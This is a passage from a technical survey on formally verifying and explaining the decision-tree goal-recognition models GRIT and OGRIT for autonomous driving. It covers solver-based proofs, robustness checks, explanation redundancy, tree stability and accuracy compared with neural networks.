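Calzavara and colleagues change the model instead of the search. In one of their examples, two trees test the same feature, with thresholds of 10 and 12, and an attacker can change that feature by up to 2. If its value is 11, the attacker can fool one tree by lowering it and the other by raising it, but cannot do both. Checking each tree separately misses this conflict. They train an ordinary ensemble and prune it until thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the permitted change apart. The attacker can then move a feature across a threshold in at most one tree, so the results for single trees can be combined. For *m* trees with *N* nodes in total, verification takes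 time proportional to $N + m\log m$. They report an "acceptable loss of accuracy".

This method would suit a check against sensor noise, where the changes are small. It would not help with the floor at Heckstrasse, which covers every speed and angle at once, because no spacing between thresholds is wide enough for a change of unlimited size.

### How long proofs take in practice

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, trained eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets and verified them with the MILP method. Checking the test sets took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. This time grew exponentially or nearly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees in a random forest cut verification time by a factor of 10 to over 1,000. Boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier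 ones, were about ten times faster to verify than most forests, but the ensembles also differed in size, which may explain part of the gap.

The training methods designed to make models more robust did not always lower accuracy. On a fraud-detection dataset, an ordinary random forest was right on 77% of cases but stayed right under small changes to the input on only 10%. A forest trained with a method called Groot was also right on 77%, and stayed right on 76%. But on a credit dataset, Groot lowered accuracy from 73% to 70%. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can score well on robustness by mostly predicting the most common answer. A goal predictor that did this would miss rare turns.

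Searching the whole input space is harder than checking robustness, which concerns one input at a time. Chandra and colleagues search the whole space for *glitches*, places where steadily increasing one feature makes the output jump one way and then back within a short distance. In their example, a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. GRIT may have a glitch at Heckstrasse, where turning the stopped car in the counterexample further left seems to raise its straight-on likelihood. If this likelihood is also higher when the car points straight ahead, it falls and then rises as the angle grows.

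A solver needs three copies of the model to find a glitch. Chandra and colleagues searched 15 models one feature at a time, using both Z3 and Gurobi, a MILP solver. On one diabetes model, Gurobi took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 took 1,149 seconds. On ten of the models, Z3 finished no searches within 5,000 seconds, while Gurobi finished most of them. Their tool could usually handle up to 1,000 trees in about an hour and a half. Z3 was a reasonable choice for GRIT's few trees, but a MILP solver is probably worth trying too if large ensembles replace them.

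Counting failures is harder still. Naik and colleagues tested their region-counting method, described earlier, on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. It solved 1,552 within half an hour each, while the best alternative solved 721. Its estimates are within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, but the estimate helps show whether a counterexample is an isolated case or part of a widespread fault.

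### Simplifying a proof, and enforcing a rule

Using a property's structure can sometimes save more time than switching to a better solver. Kumar wanted to prove that stronger shaking never lowers a model's predicted risk. Z3 took 480 seconds to prove this with two copies of the full 100-tree model. But if no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall. Checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total. This shortcut is sound but incomplete, because the sum can rise even when one tree's output falls.

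A similar shortcut could extend GRIT's proofs from likelihoods to probabilities. A goal's probability cannot fall if its own likelihood does not fall and no other goal's likelihood rises. If a goal's tree passed the correct-lane check, the check also shows that leaving the correct lane for that goal never raises its likelihood. Suppose a car at Heckstrasse moves from the left-turn lane to the straight-on lane and nothing else changes. If the trees for both goals passed the check, the straight-on likelihood does not fall and the left-turn likelihood does not rise. The probability of going straight on therefore cannot fall, and proving this takes no further solver run.

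Kumar also measured how making a model satisfy rules affects its accuracy. The most accurate model in the main comparison was right on 82.5% of test sites but violated all four rules, including the one about shaking and another that sites with deep groundwater are safe. Training can force a model's output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. With this constraint on three features, the model satisfied the rule about shaking, but its accuracy fell to 69.3% and it still violated the other three. A different type of tree model, with all four features constrained, satisfied three rules at an accuracy of 67.2%, down from 80.1% without constraints. None of the 33 versions Kumar trained both satisfied every rule and had an accuracy above 80%.

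A loss of 13 percentage points is large, but the loss may be different in driving. These constraints applied across the whole input space, and some of the violations were in regions with very little data. Forcing the output to move in one direction everywhere can also remove real patterns. A developer could instead use a counterexample to find the faulty leaf, change only its value, and verify the tree again. This is much easier with one tree per goal than with 100 trees that all contribute to the output.

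### Neural networks that steer

Gerlach and colleagues say that exact verification is generally possible for tree ensembles, though it takes a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. The theoretical worst case does not explain the difference, because verifying robustness is NP-complete for networks of *ReLUs* too, as Chen and colleagues note. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Size matters more in practice. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 5,000 of them has up to 2^5000 on-off patterns to consider, far more than the number of pairs of leaves in two of GRIT's trees.

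*Bound propagation* takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output, without examining the patterns separately. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above its curve and one below. The final range is therefore never too narrow but often too wide, which makes the method sound but incomplete.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used this method on four networks that use a camera image to steer a simulated car travelling at a constant 20 mph. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban road. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other was also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

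Describing fog as a range of inputs is difficult. If every pixel can vary independently, the range includes images that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered the view from each camera position twice, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two images:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

This leaves one unknown number, *s*, for each position. They split its range into 16 parts and bounded each separately, because narrower ranges give tighter bounds.

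The property also limited how much the steering could change. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and at 20 mph a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that space in 1.85 seconds. The average change in steering along the road, compared with clear conditions, therefore had to stay within 0.84 degrees.

Each check took a few minutes, and the results matched simulated driving in 10 of the 12 cases with fog, darkness or low sun. Ghalan and colleagues had chosen the 1.85 seconds using the highway drives, so the six matches there are weaker evidence than the four on the urban road. In the two mismatches, the network kept its lane in simulation but failed the check. The check allowed the fog or darkness to vary from one position to the next, and some of these variations, which no drive had included, pushed the steering past the limit.

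Two of the urban matches are also less convincing than they look. The network trained in clear conditions left its lane in full fog and in full low sun, but its average steering change in those conditions was only 0.69 and 0.37 of the limit. It failed the check because of intermediate strengths, at which nobody had driven the car. Ghalan and colleagues see this as evidence that verification can find failures between test cases. But staying within the steering limit at full strength did not keep the car in its lane, possibly because a drifting car's camera captures images from new positions, which the check does not cover.

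### Trees and networks compared

The table compares these guarantees with GRIT's.

| Model | Size | Property | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT at Heckstrasse | 2 trees, up to 128 leaves each | Probability of going straight on is above 0.2 | Every car in the straight-on lane, within the formula's assumptions | Exact |
| Kumar | 100 trees, 2,380 leaves in total | Model obeys a physical rule | Every site within set ranges of four features | Exact |
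| Chen and colleagues | 200 trees | Small changes to an image of a digit do not alter the answer | Images close to each test image | Sound but incomplete |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs | Average steering change stays within a limit | Blends of two images at recorded camera positions | Sound but incomplete |

It is therefore possible to verify some neural networks for driving. But the networks in this test only steer, and they are small because bounding a larger network takes more computation. The result does not show that anyone could verify a trajectory predictor like DeMo++, which outputs six paths for each car. DeMo++ is also a Transformer, and Transformers multiply internal values together, which is harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is.

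GRIT's inputs also make its proofs easier. They come from a list of objects and a map, so an engineer can write "the car is in the left-turn lane" as a condition on one feature, which would be impractical with camera pixels. A neural network could use the same inputs. Ghalan and colleagues cite exact SMT methods for neural networks dating back to 2017, and a network with GRIT's eight features and a few dozen ReLUs might well be small enough for them. If so, an engineer could try to prove the same lane properties and probability floors for the network, and the main reason to prefer the tree would be that people can read it.

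## What makes a tree readable, and whether people understand it

Brewitt and colleagues call GRIT's trees interpretable and support this with one example, a sentence explaining how the tree assigned a car to one leaf. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* does the same for OGRIT. Neither paper reports a test with people. The OGRIT paper lists improved trust and easier debugging as expected benefits of interpretability. A passenger deciding whether to trust a prediction wants a quick reason for it, while an engineer looking for a fault may need to understand a whole tree.

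### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that researchers use "interpretability" for several different properties. Three of them concern how a model works. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. Its training is *transparent* if a person can understand how the learning algorithm arrived at the model. Lipton does not regard trees as inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

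A person can easily simulate one of GRIT's trees for one car. Brewitt and colleagues limited the depth to 7 to make the trees easier to read (the average is 6.19), so finding a likelihood takes at most seven comparisons. Finding a goal's probability takes more work because it requires the tree for every goal the car could reach. With two goals, a person follows two paths, making up to 14 comparisons, and then applies Bayes' rule. With four goals, there are up to 28 comparisons. An engineer could do this with a pen in a few minutes, but a passenger could not do it in a moving car.

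Understanding what the trees do for *every* car is much harder. GRIT's 47 trees can have 6,016 leaves in total, and even the two for cars from the west at Heckstrasse can have 256 together. OGRIT uses the same seven trees at every junction, with at most 896 leaves in total. But each of its trees has to cover many road layouts, so a reader has to imagine more situations at each leaf.

GRIT's trees are fairly decomposable. Brewitt and colleagues chose features that are easy to interpret, such as speed and distance, and they gave each goal type its own tree because a combined tree would have been more complicated. The thresholds are harder to interpret. One of OGRIT's tests checks whether the path to the goal is shorter than 84.73 metres, but nothing in driving changes at that distance. CART-style training chose that value because it separated the recorded examples well.

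A reader could also easily misread some tests without knowing how GRIT codes an empty lane. Its formulas treat an empty oncoming lane as a vehicle 100 metres away, so a test for a distance above 60 metres would give the same answer for an empty lane as for a vehicle 80 metres away.

The training is transparent in the sense that an engineer can recalculate the information gain of any split and see why the algorithm chose that test over the others at that point in the tree. But a feature that the tree never tests may still be informative. Acceleration, for example, may be good evidence of a driver's goal but go unused because speed gives much the same information and has a slightly higher gain.

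### Reading one path

Brewitt and colleagues give an example from the tree for going straight on at Heckstrasse. Their path explanation gives two reasons for a likelihood of 0.291: the car is in the right lane for going straight on, which has a weight of 1.97, and it points more than 0.05 radians to the left, which has a weight of 0.30. Multiplying the root's value of 0.5 by both weights gives 0.296, which differs slightly from 0.291 because the weights are rounded.

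They say that this explanation makes sense because a car angled to the left will probably turn left. But the probability of this car going straight on would be at least 58%, as calculated earlier, not 0.291. So if the printed tree is the one GRIT uses, the explanation suggests a left turn while GRIT predicts that the car will go straight on.

The sentence correctly describes one tree, but it misleads because it leaves out the other tree and the priors. A fuller explanation would be at least twice as long. It would give the path for each goal, say how common each goal is, and end with the probability.

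A separate problem is that each weight depends on which tests came before it, because it measures the change from the node above. For example, the tree for the invented junction in the first section tested speed and then angle, but the same 100 cars could have gone through a tree that tested angle first. Of the 20 angled cars, 18 turned, which gives the first node a value of 0.93. Eighteen of the 20 were slow, and 17 of those turned. The 18 slow, angled cars end up in the same leaf as before.

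| Order of tests | Weight of low speed | Weight of angle | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, then angle | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Angle, then speed | 1.03 | 1.86 | 0.96 |

The car, the data and the output are the same in both rows, but speed was the main reason for the prediction according to the first row and hardly mattered according to the second.

Averaging over the possible orders would remove this dependence. Shapley values, which the explanation tool SHAP uses, are based on the same idea. Averaging works best with likelihood ratios, because they can grow without limit. Low speed multiplies the ratio by 5.25 if it comes first and by 1.89 if it comes second, and the geometric mean of these is 3.1. For angle, the factors are 13.5 and 4.86, with a mean of 8.1. The two means multiply to 25.5, the likelihood ratio for the leaf. But the calculation needs counts for splits the tree never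 made, so a reader could no longer check the weights against the printed tree.

OGRIT's sample explanation concerns a car at a roundabout with a likelihood of 0.0003 for a certain exit. It gives three reasons: the path to the exit is shorter than 84.73 metres (weight 1.32), the car is angled more than 0.61 radians to the right (weight 0.05), and the path is longer than 35.05 metres (weight 0.01). Path length appears as both weak evidence for the exit and very strong evidence against it, and a single distance, such as 50 metres, meets both conditions.

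It would be clearer to say that the car is between 35 and 85 metres from the exit and already pointing about 35 degrees to the right. A reader could then guess that the driver is probably leaving by an earlier exit. However, this version cannot reuse the published weights. The second weight for path length applies only to cars that have already passed the angle test, so multiplying the two weights would not isolate the effect of distance.

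OGRIT's trees also test for occlusion, so a path explanation might include "because the oncoming lane is hidden" among the reasons a goal is likely. The lane is hidden from the ego vehicle, but the other driver may be able to see it.

More generally, the "because" in a path explanation refers to the cause of the tree's output, not the cause of the driver's behaviour. A driver who steers left to avoid a parked van and a driver who is about to turn left can produce the same features and so get the same explanation. The tree has learned that the angle and the turn tend to occur together in the recordings. IGP2, the planning-based method described earlier, comes closer to giving a driver's reason, but its explanation is only as good as its assumption that drivers choose sensible routes.

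### Tests that an explanation does not need

Path explanations can also be longer than necessary. The tree from the first section gives a slow, angled car a 0.94 chance of turning, and the path lists two reasons, low speed and the angle. The tree predicts a turn whenever the chance is above one half. Low speed is enough to explain that prediction, because slow cars with a small angle still have a 0.67 chance of turning.

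Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a precise definition. Let $S_j$ be the range of values that a path allows for feature *j*, and let *c* be the answer at its leaf. A set *Z* of the path's features is sufficient if

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{j\in Z} x_j \in S_j\Big) \Rightarrow \text{the tree answers } c$$

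An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. If the explanation has fewer features than the path, the path is redundant. Since each feature has one range, this definition also merges repeated tests on the same feature, like the two on path length in OGRIT's example.

Some redundant tests are unavoidable, however good the training algorithm. Suppose a driver will stop if the light is red, a pedestrian is crossing or there is a queue ahead. A tree has to test these conditions one at a time. If it tests for the queue last, the path for a driver who stops for a queue has three tests: the light is not red, nobody is crossing, and there is a queue, even though the queue alone is sufficient. In any other order, the same happens with whichever condition is tested last. Izza and colleagues prove that with *m* such conditions, every exact tree has a path with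 *m* tests where one would do.

They also measured how common redundancy is, using two tree-learning programs on dozens of public datasets. With Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of 6, an average of 32.1% of paths were redundant. With ITI, which often grew much deeper trees, the average was 46.9%. The redundant paths covered an average of 20.1% and 37.7% of the input space, respectively, though on some datasets they covered 89% and 98%. These coverage figures are calculated by counting all combinations of feature values equally, so they could be quite different for the inputs that actually occur.

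A path can test more features than are needed to explain its answer. On a dataset of thyroid patients, one ITI path had a length of 40, but five or six features were enough. Small trees also have such redundant paths. Izza and colleagues examined 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had at least one redundant path. In the first tree in the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four paths were redundant. Programs that search for the smallest accurate tree also produced them. In one such tree, a path tested five features when two were sufficient.

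Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That is fair given their definition, but the shortest explanation is not always the most useful. For the slow, angled car, leaving the angle out of the explanation hides the difference between a 0.67 and a 0.94 chance of turning. A planner might brake harder at 0.94, and an engineer would want to know why it did.

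This matters for GRIT because its leaves hold numbers instead of answers such as "turn" or "no turn". An explanation of why a likelihood is exactly 0.291 can leave out a feature only if every leaf that then becomes reachable also holds 0.291, which is probably rare. Redundant features are common when the question is coarser, such as why a likelihood is low or which goal comes first.

The published Heckstrasse path is an example. The lane proof discussed earlier shows that cars in the left-turn lane have an even lower straight-on likelihood than 0.291. So for any car from the west, an angle of more than 0.05 radians to the left guarantees a straight-on likelihood below 0.3, whichever lane the car is in. The angle fully explains the low likelihood, so the explanation doesn't need the lane, which has a weight of 1.97.

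### Removing the unnecessary tests

Izza and colleagues remove redundant features with a simple procedure. It starts with all the features on the path and lets one of them take any value. It then searches the tree for a newly reachable leaf with a different answer. If there is one, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the procedure drops it permanently. It then tests the next feature.

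Removing the redundancy from one path takes time that grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same authors, reports an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Computing time is therefore no reason to show people the longer explanation. No more features can be dropped from the result, but another explanation may have fewer, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

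A prediction can have several valid explanations. In the two-tree example used earlier to explain solvers, a fast car in the straight-on lane that is not angled to the left will most probably go straight on, with a probability of 0.842. Its lane and angle are enough to guarantee that this goal ranks first, because the probability is at least 0.571 at any speed. Its lane and speed are also enough, because the probability is at least 0.659 at any angle. The lane alone is not enough, since a slow, angled car in that lane gets only 0.326. Which of the two explanations the procedure returned would depend on the order in which it removed features.

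A *contrastive explanation* instead lists a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the answer to change. This car has two: {lane}, because moving it to the left-turn lane would be enough, and {angle, speed}, because in its current lane it would have to be both slow and angled to the left. Izza and colleagues prove that each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive one, and that removing any of its features would leave it sharing none with at least one of them. Here the abductive explanations are {lane, angle} and {lane, speed}. Both contain the lane, and {angle, speed} shares one feature with each.

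Contrastive explanations seem well suited to a person checking a planner. They show what the ego vehicle should watch for, in this case the other car slowing down and starting to angle left. They also take little computation for a single tree, because there is at most one for each path that leads to a different answer.

A search for an input that changes the most probable goal has to cover combinations of leaves from several trees, as a proof about goal probabilities does. An engineer could run this search with an SMT solver, holding some features fixed and letting the others vary.

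### When retraining changes the tree

An engineer who has learned to read a tree may have to start again when it is retrained on new data. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) describe a hospital that trains a tree on a small dataset and retrains it after recording more patients. The new tree may look very different from the one the doctors know, which makes them less likely to use it. Bertsimas and Digalakis also ask how far anyone can trust what a tree seems to show about the world if slightly different data would have produced a different tree.

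Many different trees can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman, the lead author of the CART book, called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same murder. A few extra training examples can therefore change which tree is learned. Greedy training makes this instability worse, because a different test at the root may change all the tests below it.

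In the invented junction, speed had nearly twice the information gain of angle, so adding a few more cars would not change the feature at the root. Deeper in a tree, nodes contain fewer examples, and the top two features are more likely to have similar gains. Features that carry similar information, such as a car's speed and the speed of the vehicle in front, are also likely to have similar gains.

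To measure how much a tree has changed, Bertsimas and Digalakis first compare individual paths. For numerical features, the distance between paths *p* and *q* is

$$d(p,q)=\sum_j \frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2\,(u_j-l_j)}+\lambda\cdot[\text{the answers differ}]$$

Here $l_j^p$ and $u_j^p$ are the lowest and highest values of feature *j* that path *p* allows, $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the feature's limits, and the bracket is 1 if the two paths' answers differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose speeds run from 0 to 20 metres per second, and retraining moves the threshold for the fast leaf from 8 to 7. The path now covers speeds from 7 to 20 instead of 8 to 20, so the distance between the old and new paths is 1/40. If the leaf's answer also changed, the distance would increase by λ. The distance between two trees is computed from the best match between their paths.

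This measure ignores the order of the tests, so two trees have a distance of zero if they divide the inputs into the same boxes and give each box the same answer. That is reasonable for judging predictions, but GRIT's edge weights could still differ between the two trees, and an engineer could see new explanations from a predictor whose behaviour had not changed.

Bertsimas and Digalakis use the measure to select the most stable trees from a large collection. Across six medical case studies, this improved stability by 38% on average and lowered predictive power by 4.6%. A random forest also improves stability by averaging many trees, but the result is no longer a single readable tree.

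The GRIT and OGRIT papers do not report how much their trees change with retraining. Traffic recordings can supply far more examples than a small medical study, which should make the trees more stable, although many of the examples come from the same vehicles. Researchers could easily measure the changes by training on different sets of recordings and comparing the trees. Such changes matter more for readability than for proof, because a solver can recheck the new trees in seconds, but an engineer might need hours to study them.

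### What happens when people use trees

Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, compared how well people could interpret a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. The tree and the rules did better than the network by statistically significant margins. This is good evidence that trees are easier to follow than networks, though it is unsurprising, because following a network by hand takes a lot of arithmetic. The comparison doesn't show that people understand a tree well enough to find its faults.

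*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver et al., 2016) used a survey of 98 questions with 69 respondents to test how features such as the number of leaves, the depth and the number of branches at each node affect comprehension. How far down the tree a person had to go to answer a question mattered most. This finding supports GRIT's depth limit for questions about one car, which need only one path per tree. It supports the limit less for questions about the whole tree, such as when the tree favours a left turn, because those involve every leaf.

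A depth limit is also only a rough guide to what people find easy to understand. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues (2018) measured interpretability directly with people instead of relying on a simple measure such as sparsity. Their results suggested that which measure of simplicity matched people's performance depended on the dataset. Brewitt and colleagues' depth limit of 7 is sensible, but there is no evidence that it is the right one for goal recognition.

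The study closest to this subject is *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, by Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023). They showed people several kinds of explanation for the actions of a self-driving car on a highway, including decision trees, programs and descriptions in ordinary language. Participants found the descriptions in ordinary language significantly more usable but understood the car's decisions better with a tree. Their computer science experience and whether they had watched the car succeed or fail also affected the results.

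This result suggests that asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to find out which one works. The implications for GRIT, whose path explanation turns part of a tree into a sentence, are less clear. People might like the sentence because it is in ordinary language, even if it lacks whatever made the full tree more useful, such as showing the branches that the car did not take. The study was also about the car's own decisions rather than predictions of other drivers.

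People may also want explanations in terms of purpose, which a path through a decision tree does not contain. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with GRIT's, asked 54 people to explain vehicles' behaviour in 14 scenarios and 356 people to rate explanations. Participants considered explanations in terms of purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. How much an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose was also the best predictor of how good and trustworthy people found it.

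GRIT could use its predicted goal to explain a car's movement, as in "That car is slowing down because the driver wants to turn left." The path explanation instead uses the movement to explain the prediction. Passengers would probably prefer the explanation that gives the driver's purpose, but it would be riskier for engineers because it presents the goal as a fact and sounds just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

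None of these five studies used goal-recognition trees or tested whether people can find where a predictor goes wrong, which is the task an engineer would have. Researchers could give engineers versions of GRIT's trees that contain a few faults, such as a likelihood of going straight that rises as a car turns further left, and count how many faults they find using the printed trees, path explanations, or counterexamples from a solver.

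## How accurate small trees are, and how their accuracy can be raised

Brewitt and colleagues compared GRIT with neural networks and a planning method on recorded traffic, and *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* reports a similar test of OGRIT. A neural network was the most accurate method overall in both tests, although GRIT was about as accurate at two of the four sites where it was tested.

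### Traffic filmed from above

The recordings come from three datasets, inD, rounD and openDD, whose makers flew drones over junctions and roundabouts and extracted each vehicle's path from the video. GRIT's test used four sites. Three are in inD: Heckstrasse, a T-junction; Bendplatz, a crossroads with marked lanes; and Frankenberg, a crossroads without marked lanes. The fourth is Neuweiler, a roundabout in rounD. OGRIT's test used the same four sites plus seven roundabouts from openDD.

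For each inD junction, both papers use one randomly chosen recording for testing, another for choosing settings such as the pruning penalty, and the rest for training. This split prevents samples of the same vehicle from appearing in both the training and the test data. But a recording typically lasts 20 minutes, and a rare turn may occur only a few times in it, so the test shows little about how well a predictor handles that turn.

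GRIT reports the share of test samples in which the true goal gets the highest probability, while OGRIT reports the average probability given to the true goal. These measures can rank predictors differently. Suppose there are two possible goals, and one predictor always gives the true goal a probability of 0.55, while another gives it 0.95 in eight cases out of ten and 0.05 in the other two. The first predictor does better on GRIT's measure (100% against 80%), but the second does better on OGRIT's (0.77 against 0.55).

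OGRIT's measure also rewards overconfidence. Suppose 70% of the cars in a situation turn left and the rest have one other goal. A predictor that gives these goals their true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A predictor that always gives the left turn a probability of 1 scores 0.70, even though it gives the true goal a probability of 0 in 30% of cases. Averaging the logarithm of the probability would remove this incentive, because a single true goal with a probability of 0 would make the score infinitely bad. This matters for a planner, since Zoox reported overconfidence as the fault after its crash in Las Vegas.

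### GRIT and OGRIT against their rivals

The most accurate of the methods compared with GRIT was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. GRIT was about as accurate as the LSTM at Heckstrasse and Bendplatz, and slightly less accurate at Frankenberg and the roundabout. Brewitt and colleagues suggest that the LSTM extracts more information from the raw trajectory than GRIT's features contain.

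The LSTM received only the target vehicle's movements, with no information about the vehicle in front or oncoming traffic. It still outperformed GRIT, which had this information, and this suggests that a vehicle's history is very useful for prediction. GRIT's features can be the same for a car that has been standing still for ten seconds and one that has just stopped.

IGP2, the planning-based method described earlier, judges each goal by how well a driver's movements fit the best route to it. According to Brewitt (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, IGP2 uses the A* search algorithm to find the best plan to each possible goal from where the ego vehicle first saw the other vehicle, and again from where that vehicle is now. A small difference in cost between the two plans gives the goal a high likelihood. If a driver has moved into the left-turn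 lane, for example, going straight on now requires a detour, so its likelihood falls. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihoods into probabilities, as in GRIT.

IGP2 was less accurate than GRIT, partly because it sometimes found no plan to the true goal and gave that goal a probability of 0. This happened in 10.1% of samples at Bendplatz and 7.0% at Frankenberg, but in about 1% at the other two sites. IGP2's settings may also have lowered its accuracy. At the three junctions, its cost function had a weight of 1,000 for heading and 0 for time, acceleration and angular velocity. Slowing down is often an early sign of a turn, but with these weights it probably had little effect on IGP2's predictions.

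A version of GRIT without trees, which used only the prior probabilities of the reachable goals, was less accurate than GRIT, so the trees add information. GR-ESP, a method based on a deep neural network, was much less accurate than the other methods until the vehicle had almost reached its goal. It samples 100 possible paths covering the next four seconds and counts how many end nearest to each goal. If none reaches a goal, it extends them with further forecasts, and errors in the early forecasts may carry over into the later ones.

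OGRIT was more accurate than IGP2 everywhere except Heckstrasse. It was also nearly as accurate as a version given the information hidden from the ego vehicle, so occlusion reduced its accuracy only slightly on average. The LSTM again did best overall. This time it used the same features as OGRIT, with −1 in place of missing values, but it also had their whole history. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues give this history and the LSTM's much larger number of parameters as likely reasons for its lead.

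They also say that the LSTM is too large to verify. Its layer sizes imply roughly 70,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, and Ghalan and colleagues have since obtained guarantees for steering networks with up to 101,888 ReLUs. An LSTM would still be harder to verify than a ReLU network of the same size, because it multiplies internal values by each other and repeats this at every step of the sequence.

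Both tree methods are fast. GRIT takes 4.9 milliseconds per vehicle on average and OGRIT takes 26, mainly because OGRIT also works out what is hidden. A car at 50 km/h travels 36 centimetres in 26 milliseconds. OGRIT would take about half a second to process twenty vehicles one after another, which is slow for a moving car. Calculating the hidden areas once for all the vehicles would shorten this, as would using a faster programming language than Python. In the GRIT test, the LSTM was faster than GRIT, and IGP2 was too slow to run in real time.

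### Two limits of the OGRIT comparison

OGRIT was more accurate than GRIT at every site, but the test put GRIT at a severe disadvantage. GRIT cannot handle missing values, so Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues removed every feature that occlusion could hide. This left GRIT without a vehicle's speed, acceleration, or any information about the vehicle in front or oncoming traffic, even when the ego vehicle could see all of them. The gap was largest at Neuweiler, where one of the removed features, the roundabout exit number, was especially informative.

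The result shows that such features are worth using when they are available, but not that OGRIT's general trees are better than GRIT's site-specific ones when both have the same information. A fairer test would fill in each of GRIT's missing features with a default value, as was done for the LSTM.

The second limit concerns how well OGRIT works at locations outside its training data. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues trained it on the seven openDD roundabouts and tested it on Neuweiler. For this test they gave it only one feature, the angle between the vehicle and its goal, because that feature generalised well. OGRIT did much better than IGP2, but the LSTM did better than OGRIT overall, especially after the vehicle had completed 60% of its trajectory.

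A tree with one feature can only divide the possible angles into ranges and give each range a likelihood. It cannot use speed, lanes or other traffic, so the test doesn't show whether the patterns OGRIT learns from those features carry over to a new site. The paper doesn't specify which data were used to choose the feature. If they included data from Neuweiler, the test was not fully independent. The test also covers only roundabouts, so it doesn't show how well OGRIT would perform at a new crossroads.

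The LSTM design dates from 1997, so the gap in accuracy between small trees and today's Transformers may be wider than either paper shows. The gap is hard to estimate because researchers usually score trajectory models such as DeMo++ by the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, which cannot be converted into a share of correctly ranked goals.

### Predicting lane changes

*Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux, 2022) also compares six types of learned model, including a decision tree and a neural network, and ten ways of combining models. It uses drone recordings of German two-lane highways and up to 24 measurements of each car and its four nearest neighbours. MOBIL, a hand-written rule that compares the accelerations a driver could expect in each lane, was much less accurate than the learned models.

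Their best models, neural networks and *stacked* ensembles, predicted lane changes up to four seconds ahead with a total accuracy above 98%. In a stacked ensemble, one model learns how to combine the outputs of several others.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most cars stay in their lane. Of the 2,562 cars in the right lane, 371 moved out to overtake, so a model that never predicted overtaking would be right 85.5% of the time. For cars in the left lane, a model that never predicted a return to the right would be right 92.5% of the time. The inputs also include sideways speed, so the model may sometimes be detecting a lane change that has already begun.

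Overtaking looks like a good task for a small tree. The cars that overtook were closing on the vehicle in front at 6.4 metres per second on average, compared with 0.3 for those that stayed in the right lane. Khelfa and colleagues found that three variables explain most of the decision to overtake, but that returning to the right lane depends on nearly all the distances and speeds they examined. A tree tests one feature at a time, so it would need many more tests to predict the return.

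### Giving a tree some memory

If the LSTM is more accurate because it uses a car's past motion, the simplest remedy is to give the tree features that summarise that motion, such as how long the car has been stationary or its lowest speed in the past three seconds. OGRIT already has one such feature, the change in heading over the past second. These features are easy to understand, and each leaf of the tree still covers a box in feature space.

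The new features are related to the old ones, so the solver needs a few more formulas to describe these relations. For example, a car's lowest speed in the past three seconds cannot be higher than its current speed. Leaving out one of these formulas can produce impossible counterexamples but cannot make a proof invalid, as with the formula that put a car in exactly one lane.

### Learning from a larger model

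Brewitt and colleagues suggest using distillation to make GRIT more accurate, which means training the tree on a neural network's predictions. A recorded example shows only whether a car turned left. A network's estimate that the car had a 0.8 chance of turning left is more informative, because it reflects what many similar cars did. The network can also label situations that nobody recorded, which gives the tree more examples for its deepest nodes.

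However, distillation cannot make up for information missing from the tree's features. If the network distinguishes two cars only by their history, and the tree's features describe only the present, the tree can at best learn the average of the network's two predictions. Adding history to the features would therefore probably have to come before distillation.

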